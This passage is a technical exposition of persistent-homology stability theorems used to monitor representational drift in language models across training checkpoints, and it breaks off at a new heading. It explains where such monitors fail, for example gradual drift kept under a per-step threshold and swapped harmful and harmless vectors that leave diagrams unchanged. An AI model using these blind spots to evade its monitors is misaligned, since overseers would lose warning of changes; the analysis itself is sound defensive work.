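The unit square from the previous section has one H1 point, at (1, 1.414). Now move its two left corners 0.1 to the left and its two right corners 0.1 to the right, which makes a rectangle 1.2 wide and 1 high. The distances change as follows:

| Distance | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical sides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horizontal sides | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Diagonals | 1.414 | 1.562 | 0.148 |

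The loop is now born at 1.2, when the horizontal sides appear, and dies at 1.562, when the diagonals appear. Its birth has moved by 0.2 and its death by 0.148, so matching the old loop to the new one gives a distance of 0.2. Leaving both unmatched gives half the larger persistence, or 0.207. The bottleneck distance in H1 is the smaller value, 0.2.

The H0 diagrams are also 0.2 apart. The square has three finite bars, all ending at 1. In the rectangle, two bars still end at 1, when the vertical sides connect the points into pairs, but the third ends at 1.2, when the horizontal sides connect the pairs.

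The largest change in any pairwise distance is 0.2, which is twice the largest move. Every inequality in the chain is therefore an equality here, so no smaller constant works for all point clouds.

### Clouds without a matching

For unmatched clouds, such as those compared under input shift, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance requires a search over all possible pairings. A correspondence is a list of pairs, each with one point from cloud $X$ and one from cloud $Y$, in which every point of both clouds appears at least once. Its distortion is the largest value of $|d(x, x') - d(y, y')|$ for any two pairs $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ on the list. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion that any correspondence achieves:

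$$d_{GH}(X, Y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \min_{C}\ \operatorname{dis}(C)$$

It is zero exactly when an isometry turns one cloud into the other. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot prove that for Rips filtrations

$$d_B \le 2\, d_{GH}(X, Y)$$

Their result also covers infinite clouds, provided that finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover them.

For finite clouds, the result follows from the matched case. The two columns of the best correspondence, with points repeated wherever the list repeats them, are matched clouds of equal size. The largest change in pairwise distance from one column to the other is the distortion, $2\, d_{GH}$. Mémoli and Zhou (2022), in *Ephemeral persistence features and the stability of filtered chain complexes*, show that adding a copy of an existing point adds only bars of length zero, so the columns have the same diagrams as the original clouds.

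When the clouds do come from the same probe set, pairing them prompt by prompt is one of the correspondences in the search. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance therefore fits into the earlier chain:

$$d_B \ \le\ 2\, d_{GH} \ \le\ \max_{i,j} \big|\, d(x_i, x_j) - d(y_i, y_j) \,\big| \ \le\ 2 \max_i d(x_i, y_i)$$

For the stretched square, the outer quantities are both 0.2, so the Gromov-Hausdorff distance has to be exactly 0.1. In other cases the four quantities can be far apart:

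| Change | $d_B$ | $2\, d_{GH}$ | Largest change in distance | Twice the largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch the unit square to 1 by 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open a 3-4-5 triangle until its longest side is 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Swap two neighbouring corners of the unit square | 0 | 0 | 0.414 | 2 |
| Shift the whole unit square by 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The triangle is an instance of an example by Mémoli and Zhou. Its two shorter sides connect the three points, and the longest side completes a loop that the triangle fills immediately, so the length of the longest side doesn't appear in the diagrams. The last entry in that row assumes that the side of length 3 swings around the right-angled corner while the other two corners stay still. Swapping two corners changes which point belongs to which prompt, but the set of points stays the same.

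The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is rarely practical to calculate, because the number of possible correspondences grows very quickly with the size of the clouds. Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues (2009) proposed persistence diagrams partly as a way around this in *Gromov-Hausdorff Stable Signatures for Shapes using Persistence*. Half the bottleneck distance between two Rips diagrams is a lower bound on the Gromov-Hausdorff distance and can be computed in polynomial time. For matched clouds, the largest change in pairwise distance is even easier to find, by subtracting one distance matrix from the other.

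### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The 2009 paper by Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues states the Rips theorem without the factor of 2 because it measures thresholds as radii. Its example is two points whose distance grows slightly, say from 2 to 2.2. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between the original pair and the stretched pair is 0.1. The end of the finite H0 bar moves from 1 to 1.1 if thresholds are radii, a change of 0.1, and from 2 to 2.2 if they are edge lengths, a change of 0.2. Each version of the bound holds with equality here under its own convention.

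Botnan and Lesnick mix the conventions. They define the Rips complex by edge length but state the bound as $d_B \le d_{GH}$. The two-point example contradicts this, since it has $d_B = 0.2$ and $d_{GH} = 0.1$. Anyone who applies their bound to diagrams computed with edge lengths would underestimate the largest possible change by a factor of two.

For Čech filtrations the bound uses the Hausdorff distance, which compares two clouds where they lie in the same space. It is the smallest $r$ such that every point of either cloud is within $r$ of some point of the other. Balitskiy, Coskunuzer and Mémoli (2024), in *Geometric Bounds for Persistence*, set the two theorems side by side, and the Čech version has no factor of 2:

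$$d_B \le d_H(X, Y)$$

The location where a group's balls meet can stay fixed when the cloud moves, so only one end of each relevant distance moves. In the stretched square, the Čech loop goes from (0.5, 0.707) to (0.6, 0.781), so the bottleneck distance is 0.1, the same as the farthest any point moved. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot also consider a variant in which the location must be one of the cloud's own points. Both ends can then move, and their bound is again twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance.

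Balitskiy and colleagues note that the Čech theorem implies the Rips theorem. We can place any finite cloud, with all its pairwise distances intact, in a space where the distance between two points is the largest difference between their corresponding coordinates. Balls in that space are cubes, and if every two cubes in a group overlap, the whole group has a point in common. The Čech complex at radius $r$ therefore equals the Rips complex at edge length $2r$, so converting radii to edge lengths doubles the bound.

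### Interleaving distance

The interleaving distance compares the homology of two filtrations directly, rather than through their diagrams. The homologies are $\varepsilon$-interleaved if there are consistent maps that carry the features of each filtration at threshold $t$ into the other at $t + \varepsilon$. Going across and back must have the same effect as staying in one filtration and raising the threshold by $2\varepsilon$. The interleaving distance is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that works, or the limiting value if there is no smallest one. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot prove the Rips bound by showing that a correspondence with distortion $\varepsilon$ gives these maps. For filtrations with a single threshold, the interleaving distance equals the bottleneck distance. It also applies to filtrations with two thresholds, such as distance and density, which generally have no persistence diagram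 of the usual kind. But Botnan and Lesnick report that even approximating it to within a factor of 3 is NP-hard in this case, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

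## What do an alarm and a silent monitor each prove?

An alarm proves that the activation cloud has changed by at least a known amount, because the stability theorem limits how far the diagrams can move for a given change in the cloud. Silence proves much less, because the theorem has no converse and the bottleneck distance can be small however much the cloud has changed.

### What follows from an alarm

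Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the bottleneck distance between the reference diagram and the current one exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For matched clouds, the inequalities from the previous section give

$$\tau \ <\ d_B \ \le\ \max_{i,j} \big|\, d(x_i, x_j) - d(y_i, y_j) \,\big| \ \le\ 2 \max_i d(x_i, y_i)$$

An alarm at threshold $\tau$ proves that the distance between some pair of points changed by more than $\tau$, so at least one prompt's vector moved by more than $\tau/2$. With a threshold of 0.6, that vector moved by more than 0.3.

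Isometries don't change the diagram, so a rotation alone cannot cause an alarm. When the alarm goes off, some vector lies more than $\tau/2$ from its old position, even after an operator rotates, reflects and shifts the new cloud to fit the old one as closely as possible.

No probability enters into this argument. If the program computed both diagrams from all the points, the conclusion holds for every alarm. (With cosine distance, only the part about pairwise distances holds.)

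The real change can be much larger than the minimum an alarm proves. *Vietoris-Rips Persistent Homology, Injective Metric Spaces, and The Filling Radius* (2020) also uses the theorem to find lower bounds, in its case on the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between spheres of different dimensions. It notes that other methods have since doubled these bounds, and that the doubled value is the exact distance between a circle and an ordinary sphere, so the bound from the diagrams was only half the true distance in that case.

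### What follows from silence

If the bottleneck distance is below $\tau$, the pairwise distances may have changed by less than $\tau$ or by far more. For example, if a straight row of 101 points, spaced 1 apart, is bent into a right angle at its middle point, the distance between its ends falls from 100 to about 71, but the persistence diagrams stay the same in every homology degree. A longer row would give a larger change with the bottleneck distance still 0, so a small bottleneck distance cannot put an upper limit on drift.

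If the monitor is silent, the two diagrams can be matched so that no birth or death moves by more than $\tau$ and every bar longer than $2\tau$ has a partner. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, no bar longer than 1.2 has appeared or disappeared. An operator who cares about one loop in the reference diagram therefore knows that its bar still has a partner in the current diagram, provided that the bar is longer than $2\tau$.

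### Which bars must survive

If we know that no pairwise distance in the cloud changed by more than $\varepsilon$, then every bar longer than $2\varepsilon$ must have a partner. By the stability theorem, the bottleneck distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so some matching moves no endpoint by more than $\varepsilon$. Leaving a bar of length $\ell$ unmatched counts as shrinking it to its midpoint, which moves each endpoint by $\ell/2$. If $\ell > 2\varepsilon$, that is more than the matching allows.

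The partner's birth and death each differ from the original's by at most $\varepsilon$, so its length differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if no distance changed by more than 0.1, a loop that lasted from 2 to 3 has a partner that is born between 1.9 and 2.1, dies between 2.9 and 3.1, and so has a length between 0.8 and 1.2. The theorem doesn't guarantee a partner for a bar of length 0.15, which may vanish.

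The rule also implies that if a bar of length 1 has no possible partner in the new diagram, some pairwise distance must have changed by at least 0.5. Because the matching is symmetric, a bar longer than $2\varepsilon$ in the new diagram must also have a partner in the old one.

*Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco, 2017) describes the common practice of treating long bars as real features and short ones as noise, because long bars are stable under small changes. The survival rule makes this precise, but a bar is long only relative to $\varepsilon$. Short bars can still matter, since a model could separate two kinds of prompt by a small but consistent gap.

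### Checking the distance matrix directly

For matched clouds, the largest change in the distance matrix is a simpler check. It is never smaller than the bottleneck distance, so at any threshold it raises an alarm whenever the bottleneck distance does. It also raises an alarm for the bent row, where the bottleneck distance is 0.

Comparing the two distance matrices directly also takes less computation, because the monitor already needs both to compute the persistence diagrams. The comparison identifies the two prompts whose distance changed most, which a persistence diagram cannot do.

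So the diagrams add nothing if the question is whether any distance in a matched cloud has changed by more than $\tau$. They may still be useful because some changes in distance have little effect on them. Suppose that harmless updates often change a few distances by 3 but rarely move the diagrams by more than 0.5. To avoid constant alarms, an operator would have to set the matrix threshold above 3 but could set the bottleneck threshold just above 0.5. A new loop that moved the diagrams by 1 might then trigger only the bottleneck alarm. Whether real updates behave like this has to be tested, because the theorem doesn't settle it.

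A fair test of the diagrams must therefore also include the matrix check. Malhotra and colleagues compared their topological measure with the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and its mean pairwise distance. None of these compares the matrices entry by entry. The mean can hide two large changes in opposite directions because they cancel, while the maximum entrywise change would still be large.

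The theorem is still useful for matched clouds because it links the two measures. If the largest change in distance is 0.1, an operator knows, without computing another diagram, that every bar longer than 0.2 has survived.

### When the points have no partners

The matrix check is unavailable under input shift because two batches of user queries have no one-to-one pairing between their points. May, Krishnamoorthy and Gambill (2023) point out in *A Normalized Bottleneck Distance on Persistence Diagrams* that two distance matrices can be compared only through such a pairing, because the order of the rows is otherwise arbitrary.

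If the bottleneck distance exceeds $\tau$, the theorem guarantees that under every possible correspondence between the two sets of queries, some pairwise distance differs by more than $\tau$. The operator can establish this with one computation, though it would otherwise be hard to show for all correspondences.

An alarm also proves something about the points' positions. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) states that the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between two clouds in the same space is at most their Hausdorff distance. Together with the stability theorem, this implies that however the operator rotates and shifts one cloud, at least one point in one of the clouds has no point of the other within $\tau/2$.

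That point could be a single odd query. An alarm proves only that the two samples differ. You need a statistical threshold to conclude that the stream of queries has changed.

### Growth and outliers

Even with matched clouds, an alarm can correctly detect a change that matters little. Suppose the longest H0 bar runs from 0 to 40, and further training makes every activation vector 5% longer without changing its direction. Every distance grows by 5%, so the bar now ends at 42 and the bottleneck distance in H0 is 2. With a threshold of 1, growth of just over 2.5% would trigger an alarm.

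This growth may have no effect on the model's output. Many transformers have normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size before the next computation. If the vector goes straight into such a layer, the layer removes the 5% growth. But in most designs, a copy of the vector also bypasses the layer, and later layers add their results to that copy. Those results are then smaller relative to the copy, unless they grow as well.

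May and colleagues offer a way to separate growth from other changes in a matched cloud. They write the new distance matrix as a multiple of the old one plus a remainder:

$$D_Y = s\, D_X + \Delta$$

They choose $s$ to minimize the largest entry of $\Delta$. For uniform growth of 5%, $s$ is 1.05 and the remainder is zero. For the unit square stretched to 1 by 1.2, $s$ is 1.1 and the largest remainder is 0.1, so the stretch is 10% uniform growth plus a distortion that such growth cannot explain. A monitor could report both $s$ and the largest remainder.

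They also define a normalised bottleneck distance, which divides each cloud by its diameter (its largest pairwise distance) before computing the diagrams. They prove that

$$d_N(X, Y) \le \frac{2\, \lVert \Delta \rVert}{\operatorname{diam}(Y)}$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the largest entry of the remainder in absolute value. For the stretched square the bound is 0.128 and the actual distance, in H0, is 0.067. Uniform growth gives exactly 0. The weakness is that the diameter depends on only two points, so one stray vector that doubles it will halve every normalised bar.

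Cao, Vlontzos and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Information Retrieval with Dilation-Invariant Bottleneck Comparative Measures*, instead search for the scaling factor that brings the two diagrams closest together, because the same cloud in different units can produce a large bottleneck distance. The result can depend on which cloud is rescaled. They also propose a version that avoids this dependence by taking logarithms of the births and deaths, but it excludes any feature born at 0, which rules out H0 for Rips filtrations.

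Outliers cause a different kind of alarm. Suppose all 249 finite H0 bars of a 250-point cloud have a length of about 5. Then one vector at the edge of the cloud moves away until its nearest neighbour is 35 away, and nothing else changes. The new diagram has one bar of length 35. That bar is 30 away from an old bar of length 5 but 17.5 from the diagonal, so the best matching leaves it unmatched. The leftover old bar is only 2.5 from the diagonal, so the bottleneck distance is 17.5.

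If all 249 bars had grown from 5 to 6 instead, the bottleneck distance would have been 1. Changing one prompt therefore produces a distance 17.5 times as large as changing the spacing of the entire cloud. Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, note that extreme points usually control the bottleneck distance, and that bounds based on it are often very pessimistic about outliers.

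Whether such an alarm matters depends on the prompt, which could be garbled text or the only prompt in the probe set that tests for a dangerous behaviour. If the clouds are matched, comparing their distance matrices helps to find the cause. A single moved vector changes one row and the corresponding column, whereas uniform growth multiplies every entry by the same factor. Some filtrations are less sensitive to outliers, but they would also be less sensitive to that important prompt.

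### Slow drift

A monitor can compare each checkpoint with the one before it or with a fixed reference. Comparing successive checkpoints shows when a change happened, and Malhotra and colleagues used this approach to find the steps at which fine-tuning changed the clouds fastest. But it can miss a large change that happens gradually. If $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_T$ are the diagrams of successive checkpoints, the triangle inequality gives

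$$d_B(D_0, D_T) \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_B(D_{t-1}, D_t)$$

If every step stays just below $\tau$, the total can reach almost $T\tau$ without an alarm. Suppose the cloud with the bar of length 40 grows by 1% between checkpoints, and the threshold is 1:

| Checkpoint | Longest H0 bar | Distance from previous checkpoint | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
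| 3 | 41.2 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 0.44 | 4.18 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 0.48 | 8.81 |

The comparison with the reference raises an alarm at the third checkpoint. The step-by-step comparison has raised none by the twentieth, when the bar is 22% longer than at the start.

Real models do drift in small steps. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained recurrent networks on 18 cognitive tasks in turn, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. Accuracy stayed at 95% or above on nearly every earlier task, but the networks' activity on a fixed probe set from one task changed steadily. The correlation between activity at two checkpoints fell with every additional task between them, to 0.59 for the most distant pair.

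*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found something similar in a language model for programming. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it. By about 71 billion tokens of training, two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart had 66% of these neurons in common. But only 14% of the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at 2 trillion. The model's prediction error on the elements Wilam could test had hardly changed by then.

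Both studies tracked individual neurons or vectors, and persistence diagrams may drift less. In a related experiment on image classifiers, Si and Qin found that the similarities between images were much more stable than the vectors for single images. A monitor needs a fixed reference in either case. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) makes this need part of its definition of representational drift, which includes only changes that do not revert to an average. Recognising such changes takes observations over a long period.

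Comparison with a fixed reference also catches a sudden jump of more than $2\tau$ between successive diagrams, because by the triangle inequality at least one of the two must be more than $\tau$ from the reference. Smaller jumps can go undetected, and so can a cloud that changes and then changes back between checkpoints. Once the diagrams stay more than $\tau$ from the reference, the alarm stays on and no longer distinguishes one checkpoint from another, so the step-by-step comparison remains useful.

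Replacing the reference after every approved update would bring back the original problem, because each replacement allows another $\tau$ of drift. Operators can avoid this by keeping the first approved checkpoint as an additional reference. They can also compare every pair of checkpoints, as Si and Qin did, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 checkpoints.

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) presents a table of this kind for a network's weights, using six summary numbers from each pair of H0 and H1 diagrams. The paper standardises each number across all the checkpoints in the table, so adding a checkpoint could change every earlier distance. This would make the distances hard to use with a fixed threshold.

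### Behaviour, error rates and units

The stability theorem concerns distances between points, not a model's behaviour. When Si and Qin added a penalty that held the old representations in place, drift fell and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the networks became worse at learning new tasks. So an alarm alone is not a reason to suppress the change. A silent monitor doesn't guarantee that behaviour is unchanged either, because a very small move can carry a vector across the boundary between two answers.

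The theorem also does not take into account what the points mean. If the vectors for a harmful prompt and a harmless one were swapped, the diagrams would stay the same, but a safety classifier that used those vectors would now get both prompts wrong.

The theorem gives a false-alarm guarantee only for disturbances of a known maximum size. If running the same checkpoint on different hardware never moves a vector by more than 0.01, rounding can't push the bottleneck distance above 0.02, so a threshold of 0.02 rules out false alarms from rounding. Ordinary training has no known maximum, so experiments are needed to measure how often harmless updates exceed a threshold. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) fixed the criteria for its experiments on text streams in advance. Persistent homology would count as better only if it beat the best simpler detector at a false-positive rate suitable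 for production, without raising more false alarms when the topic of the texts legitimately changed.

The threshold also needs a unit, because layers differ so much in scale. May and colleagues prove that scaling both clouds by the same factor scales the bottleneck distance by that factor. An operator can therefore divide every distance, at every checkpoint, by the median pairwise distance in the reference cloud. At any layer, an alarm with a threshold of 0.05 then proves that some distance changed by more than 5% of that layer's reference median.

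Wilam instead used measurement noise as the unit for changes over time. Each checkpoint processed two sets of prompts generated from the same design, and the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 84%, so the remaining 16% was the noise. A persistence monitor could do the same by computing the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of two such prompt sets at one checkpoint. If an update moves the diagram by less than that distance, the change is smaller than the effect of choosing different prompts.

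## Do Wasserstein distances and summary statistics carry the same guarantee?

Wasserstein distances between persistence diagrams have their own stability theorem, but for point clouds the constant in the bound generally grows with the number of points. Some summary statistics computed from the diagrams change little when the cloud changes little, while others, such as the number of loops, can jump after an arbitrarily small change.

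### Adding up the moves

The bottleneck distance keeps only the largest move in a matching. The p-Wasserstein distance raises every move to the power $p$, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Skraba and Turner define it in a way that amounts to this:

$$W_p(D, E) = \min_{M} \Big( \sum_{(x,y) \in M} \big( |b_x - b_y|^p + |d_x - d_y|^p \big) \;+ \sum_{x\ \text{unmatched}} 2 \Big( \frac{d_x - b_x}{2} \Big)^{p} \Big)^{1/p}$$

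Here $p$ is at least 1. The second sum covers the unmatched bars, each of which shrinks to its midpoint.

*Persistence Images* (Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues, 2015) counts only the larger of the two changes in each pair, as the bottleneck distance does. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes that authors differ on which version they use. The two versions give distances that differ by a factor of at most $2^{1/p}$. With $p = 1$, an unmatched bar of length 4 adds 4 to the distance in Skraba and Turner's version and 2 in the other, so an alarm threshold chosen for one may be wrong for the other. The figures below use Skraba and Turner's version.

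As $p$ grows, the largest move dominates the sum. If the largest of $n$ moves is $m$, then

$$m \ \le\ \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p} \ \le\ n^{1/p}\, m$$

and $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so $W_p$ approaches the bottleneck distance. For example, suppose a 250-point cloud has 249 long H0 bars and each grows by 0.01. The best matching pairs each bar with its longer version, and the distance is $249^{1/p} \times 0.01$:

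| $p$ | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.017 |
| $\infty$ (bottleneck) | 0.01 |

The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ never increases as $p$ increases, so an upper limit on $W_1$ is also an upper limit on $W_2$ and on the bottleneck distance. A stability theorem for a smaller $p$ is therefore the stronger result. An upper limit on the bottleneck distance may not hold for $W_1$. In the example, the bottleneck distance is 0.01 and $W_1$ is 2.49.

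### Sensitivity and noise

Smaller values of $p$ make a monitor more sensitive to changes that affect the whole cloud. The previous section compared one outlier with a general change in spacing, starting from 249 bars of length 5. The table adds the Wasserstein distances and a third case, in which both kinds of change happen together:

| Change | Bottleneck | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bar grows to 35 | 17.5 | 25 | 30 |
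| Every bar grows to 6 | 1 | 15.8 | 249 |
| One bar grows to 35 and the others to 15 | 17.5 | 159 | 2,510 |

In the third case the outlier alone determines the bottleneck distance, which stays at 17.5 although the other 248 bars have tripled. Arnal, Cohen-Steiner and Divol (2024) explain in *Wasserstein convergence of Čech persistence diagrams for samplings of submanifolds* that, in general, if the bottleneck distance is $\varepsilon$, bars shorter than $2\varepsilon$ can change in any way that keeps them below that length without affecting the distance.

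The drawback of this sensitivity is that small random changes add up too. Suppose harmless updates move each of the 249 bars by up to 0.01. To rule out false alarms from these updates, an operator needs a threshold of 0.01 for the bottleneck distance, 0.158 for $W_2$ and 2.49 for $W_1$. If one bar then grew by 2 and the others barely moved, the first two monitors would raise an alarm and the third might not.

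The accumulated noise also depends on sample size. Arnal and colleagues studied the Čech diagrams of $n$ random points on a smooth shape of dimension $m$. They raised each bar's persistence to a power $\alpha$ and summed the results. The short bars, which come from the gaps between sample points, add a total that grows like $n^{1 - \alpha/m}$. On a 10-dimensional shape with $\alpha = 1$, doubling the number of points increases this total by about 87%. They also proved that the p-Wasserstein distance between the sample's diagram and the shape's own diagram shrinks to zero exactly when $p > m$. So on any smooth shape of dimension 2 or more, adding points makes the bottleneck distance converge to zero but not $W_2$.

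### The theorem for a fixed complex

Skraba and Turner prove a Wasserstein version of the stability theorem for two functions $f$ and $g$ on the same finite complex. As before, no simplex may have a lower value than any of its faces. Their cellular theorem is

$$W_p\big(D(f), D(g)\big) \ \le\ \Big( \sum_{\sigma} |f(\sigma) - g(\sigma)|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

where the sum covers every simplex. Letting $p$ go to infinity recovers the bottleneck theorem.

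Like the proof of the bottleneck theorem, this proof interpolates linearly from $f$ to $g$. It also uses the fact that each simplex produces at most one birth or death. While the order of the simplices stays fixed, every term in the sum over the diagram therefore also appears in the sum over the complex, so the sum over the diagram cannot be larger.

For a Rips filtration the right-hand side is very large, because one edge can set the value of many simplices. Births in H1 come from edges and deaths come from triangles, and 250 points have about 2.6 million edges and triangles in total. If every one of their values changed by 0.01, the theorem would guarantee only that $W_1$ in H1 is at most about 26,000.

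### Constants for point clouds

A much better bound is available for H0. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in any pairwise distance between two matched clouds of $n$ points. Points that are connected at threshold $t$ in the old cloud are connected at $t + \delta$ in the new one, so the shortest H0 bar, the second shortest and so on each grow by at most $\delta$. By the same argument in reverse, none shrinks by more than $\delta$. Matching the bars in order of length gives

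$$W_p \ \le\ (n-1)^{1/p}\, \delta \qquad \text{in H0}$$

The 249-bar example reaches this limit. If a monitor raises an alarm because $W_1$ in H0 exceeds 2.49, at least one pairwise distance has changed by more than 0.01.

In other degrees the number of bars can vary, but an operator can count them. If the two diagrams have $N$ bars in total, the best bottleneck matching has at most $N$ terms and moves no endpoint by more than $\delta$, so $W_p \le (2N)^{1/p}\, \delta$. With 100 loops in each diagram, a $W_2$ above 1 therefore implies that some distance changed by more than 0.05. The bottleneck distance between those diagrams must also be above 0.05, which is enough to establish the same change without computing $W_2$.

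Skraba and Turner instead bound the Wasserstein distance by the total movement of the points. Their constant depends on how many births and deaths can involve a single point. For $p = 1$ and two clouds with fewer than $M$ points each, they get

$$W_1 \ \le\ \left[ \binom{M^2 - 1}{k} + \binom{M^2 - 1}{k+1} \right] \min_{C} \sum_{(x,y) \in C} \lVert x - y \rVert$$

in homology degree $k$, where $C$ ranges over correspondences between the clouds. $M^2$ appears because a correspondence may repeat points. For two clouds of 250 points and H1, the constant is about 2 billion. A matched probe set needs no repeats, and the same argument then gives $\binom{n}{k+1}$, or 31,125. Both are far too large for choosing an alarm threshold.

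For $p > 1$, the published bound also needs an extra factor of $2^{(p-1)/p}$, because both ends of an edge can move. In the two-point cloud from the section on bottleneck stability, each point moves 0.1 and the distance between them grows from 2 to 2.2. Every $W_p$ is then 0.2, but the published bound falls towards 0.1 as $p$ grows.

Skraba and Turner prove that the stability constant can be independent of the number of points for H0 in any fixed dimension, and for H1 in the plane, where moving one point affects at most 18 births and deaths. Their H0 constant comes from the maximum number of directions that can all be at least 60 degrees apart. The available bound on that number grows exponentially with dimension, so it doesn't help with vectors with thousands of coordinates.

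For H1 in three or more dimensions, no such constant exists. The counterexample has one point at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and the other points at the corners of a row of thin rectangles on its surface. Neighbouring rectangles share a long side, like the gaps in a ladder. The long sides are slightly shorter than 1 and the diagonals slightly longer. Each rectangle's loop forms when the threshold reaches the length of its long sides, and without the central point it would last until the threshold reached the length of its diagonals. But at threshold 1 the central point connects to all the corners and fills every loop at once.

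If the central point moves by 0.001 parallel to the long sides, it gets farther from one end of every rectangle, so every loop lasts about 0.0005 longer. With 50 suitably thin rectangles, the bottleneck distance is about 0.0005, but $W_1$ is about 0.025, or 25 times the distance the point moved. More rectangles fit if they are thinner, so this ratio has no upper limit.

### A theorem that people misapply

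Many papers justify Wasserstein distances with an older result, which Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner, Harer and Mileyko published in 2010. It concerns Lipschitz functions, whose slopes never exceed a fixed limit, and it has the form

$$W_p\big(D(f), D(g)\big) \ \le\ C^{1/p}\, \lVert f - g \rVert_\infty^{\,1 - k/p} \qquad \text{for } p \ge k$$

The number $k$ must be large enough that one bound on the sum of the $k$-th powers of the bar lengths holds for every function on the space with slope at most 1. Skraba and Turner show that on a $d$-dimensional shape, $k$ must be at least $d$. They cover the shape with small cones of height $r$. About $r^{-d}$ cones fit, and each produces a bar of length $r$, so the sum is about $r^{k-d}$, which grows without bound as the cones shrink if $k$ is less than $d$.

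Skraba and Turner call the theorem one of the most misunderstood and miscited results in the field. They list three common errors. The first is using $p = 1$ or $2$ with high-dimensional data, although $p$ must be at least the dimension. The second is claiming that the diagrams change at most in proportion to the change in the data, although the exponent $1 - k/p$ is less than 1. With $p = 2k$, for example, making the disturbance 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller. The third is applying the theorem to Rips filtrations, which it doesn't cover.

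For functions on a 4,096-dimensional space, the theorem would require $p \ge 4{,}096$. At $p = 4{,}096$, 249 equal moves give a Wasserstein distance only 0.13% above the bottleneck distance. Arnal and colleagues replace the dimension of the surrounding space with the dimension of the shape the data lie on, which may be far smaller. But their result is for Čech diagrams, and $p = 2$ is large enough only if that shape is a curve.

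### Summary statistics

Monitors often reduce each diagram to a few numbers, which are easier to plot and to feed into a classifier. Their guarantees vary:

| Summary | How much it can change |
|---|---|
| Longest finite bar | At most twice the bottleneck distance |
| Landscape, largest difference in height | At most the bottleneck distance |
| Mean H0 death, same number of points | At most the largest change in a pairwise distance |
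| Total persistence (sum of the bar lengths) | At most $W_1$ |
| Persistence image | At most a constant times $W_1$ |
| Landscape, area between the curves | No constant works for all diagrams |
| Persistent entropy | No constant works for all diagrams |
| Mean H1 death, number of H1 bars, Betti number at one threshold | Can jump |

A persistence image turns a diagram into a grid of pixels. Adams and colleagues replace each point with a smooth bump, add the bumps and integrate the sum over each pixel. They weight each bump by a function that falls to zero at the diagonal, so a new short-lived feature enters the image gradually. The constant in their bound on how much the image can change does not depend on the number of points in the diagram.

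Persistence images and total persistence add up one contribution per bar. Skraba and Turner prove that the change in such a summary can be bounded by a fixed constant times $W_p$ only when $p = 1$. For example, compare $k$ identical bars with an empty diagram. The summary is $k$ times as large as for one bar, but $W_p$ is only $k^{1/p}$ times as large. With 249 bars and $p = 2$, those factors are 249 and 15.8. A small bottleneck distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in a persistence image.

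The mean H0 death has a stronger guarantee because the number of bars is fixed. If no pairwise distance changes by more than $\delta$, each of the 249 ordered deaths changes by at most $\delta$, and so does their average. This supports using the statistic that Fay and colleagues found most informative in Mistral-7B. The mean H1 death has no such bound because the number of loops can change. If a diagram has one loop that dies at 3 and a second appears that lasts from 9 to 9.001, the mean death rises from 3 to about 6, although the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is only 0.0005.

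A persistence landscape draws a tent over each bar, peaking above the bar's midpoint at a height of half the bar's length. The first landscape is the upper outline of all the tents, the second is the height of the second-highest tent at each threshold, and so on. The heights are stable, but the area between two landscapes can be large because a small difference in height may extend over a long range. If a bar from 0 to 100 shrinks to end at 99.9, every Wasserstein distance is 0.1 and the area between the landscapes is about 5. For a bar ten times as long, the area is about 50. Skraba and Turner use this example to show that landscapes are not Lipschitz in the Wasserstein sense. They also rule out a weaker bound that uses a fixed power of the distance. If a monitor stops every filtration at the same threshold, no bar can be longer than that threshold, which removes this problem.

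Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is spread among the bars. If $p_i$ is the length of bar $i$ divided by the total, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. It is 0 for a single bar and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ bars are equally long. Atienza and colleagues prove that a small enough bottleneck distance guarantees a small change in entropy, but in their proof, "small enough" depends on the number of bars and their total length. Suppose a diagram has one bar of length 1, and 1,000 new bars of length 0.001 appear. The bottleneck distance is only 0.0005, but the entropy rises from 0 to about 4.1 (using natural logarithms). This is less of a problem for H0, because a fixed probe set always has the same number of H0 bars.

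### Why counts jump

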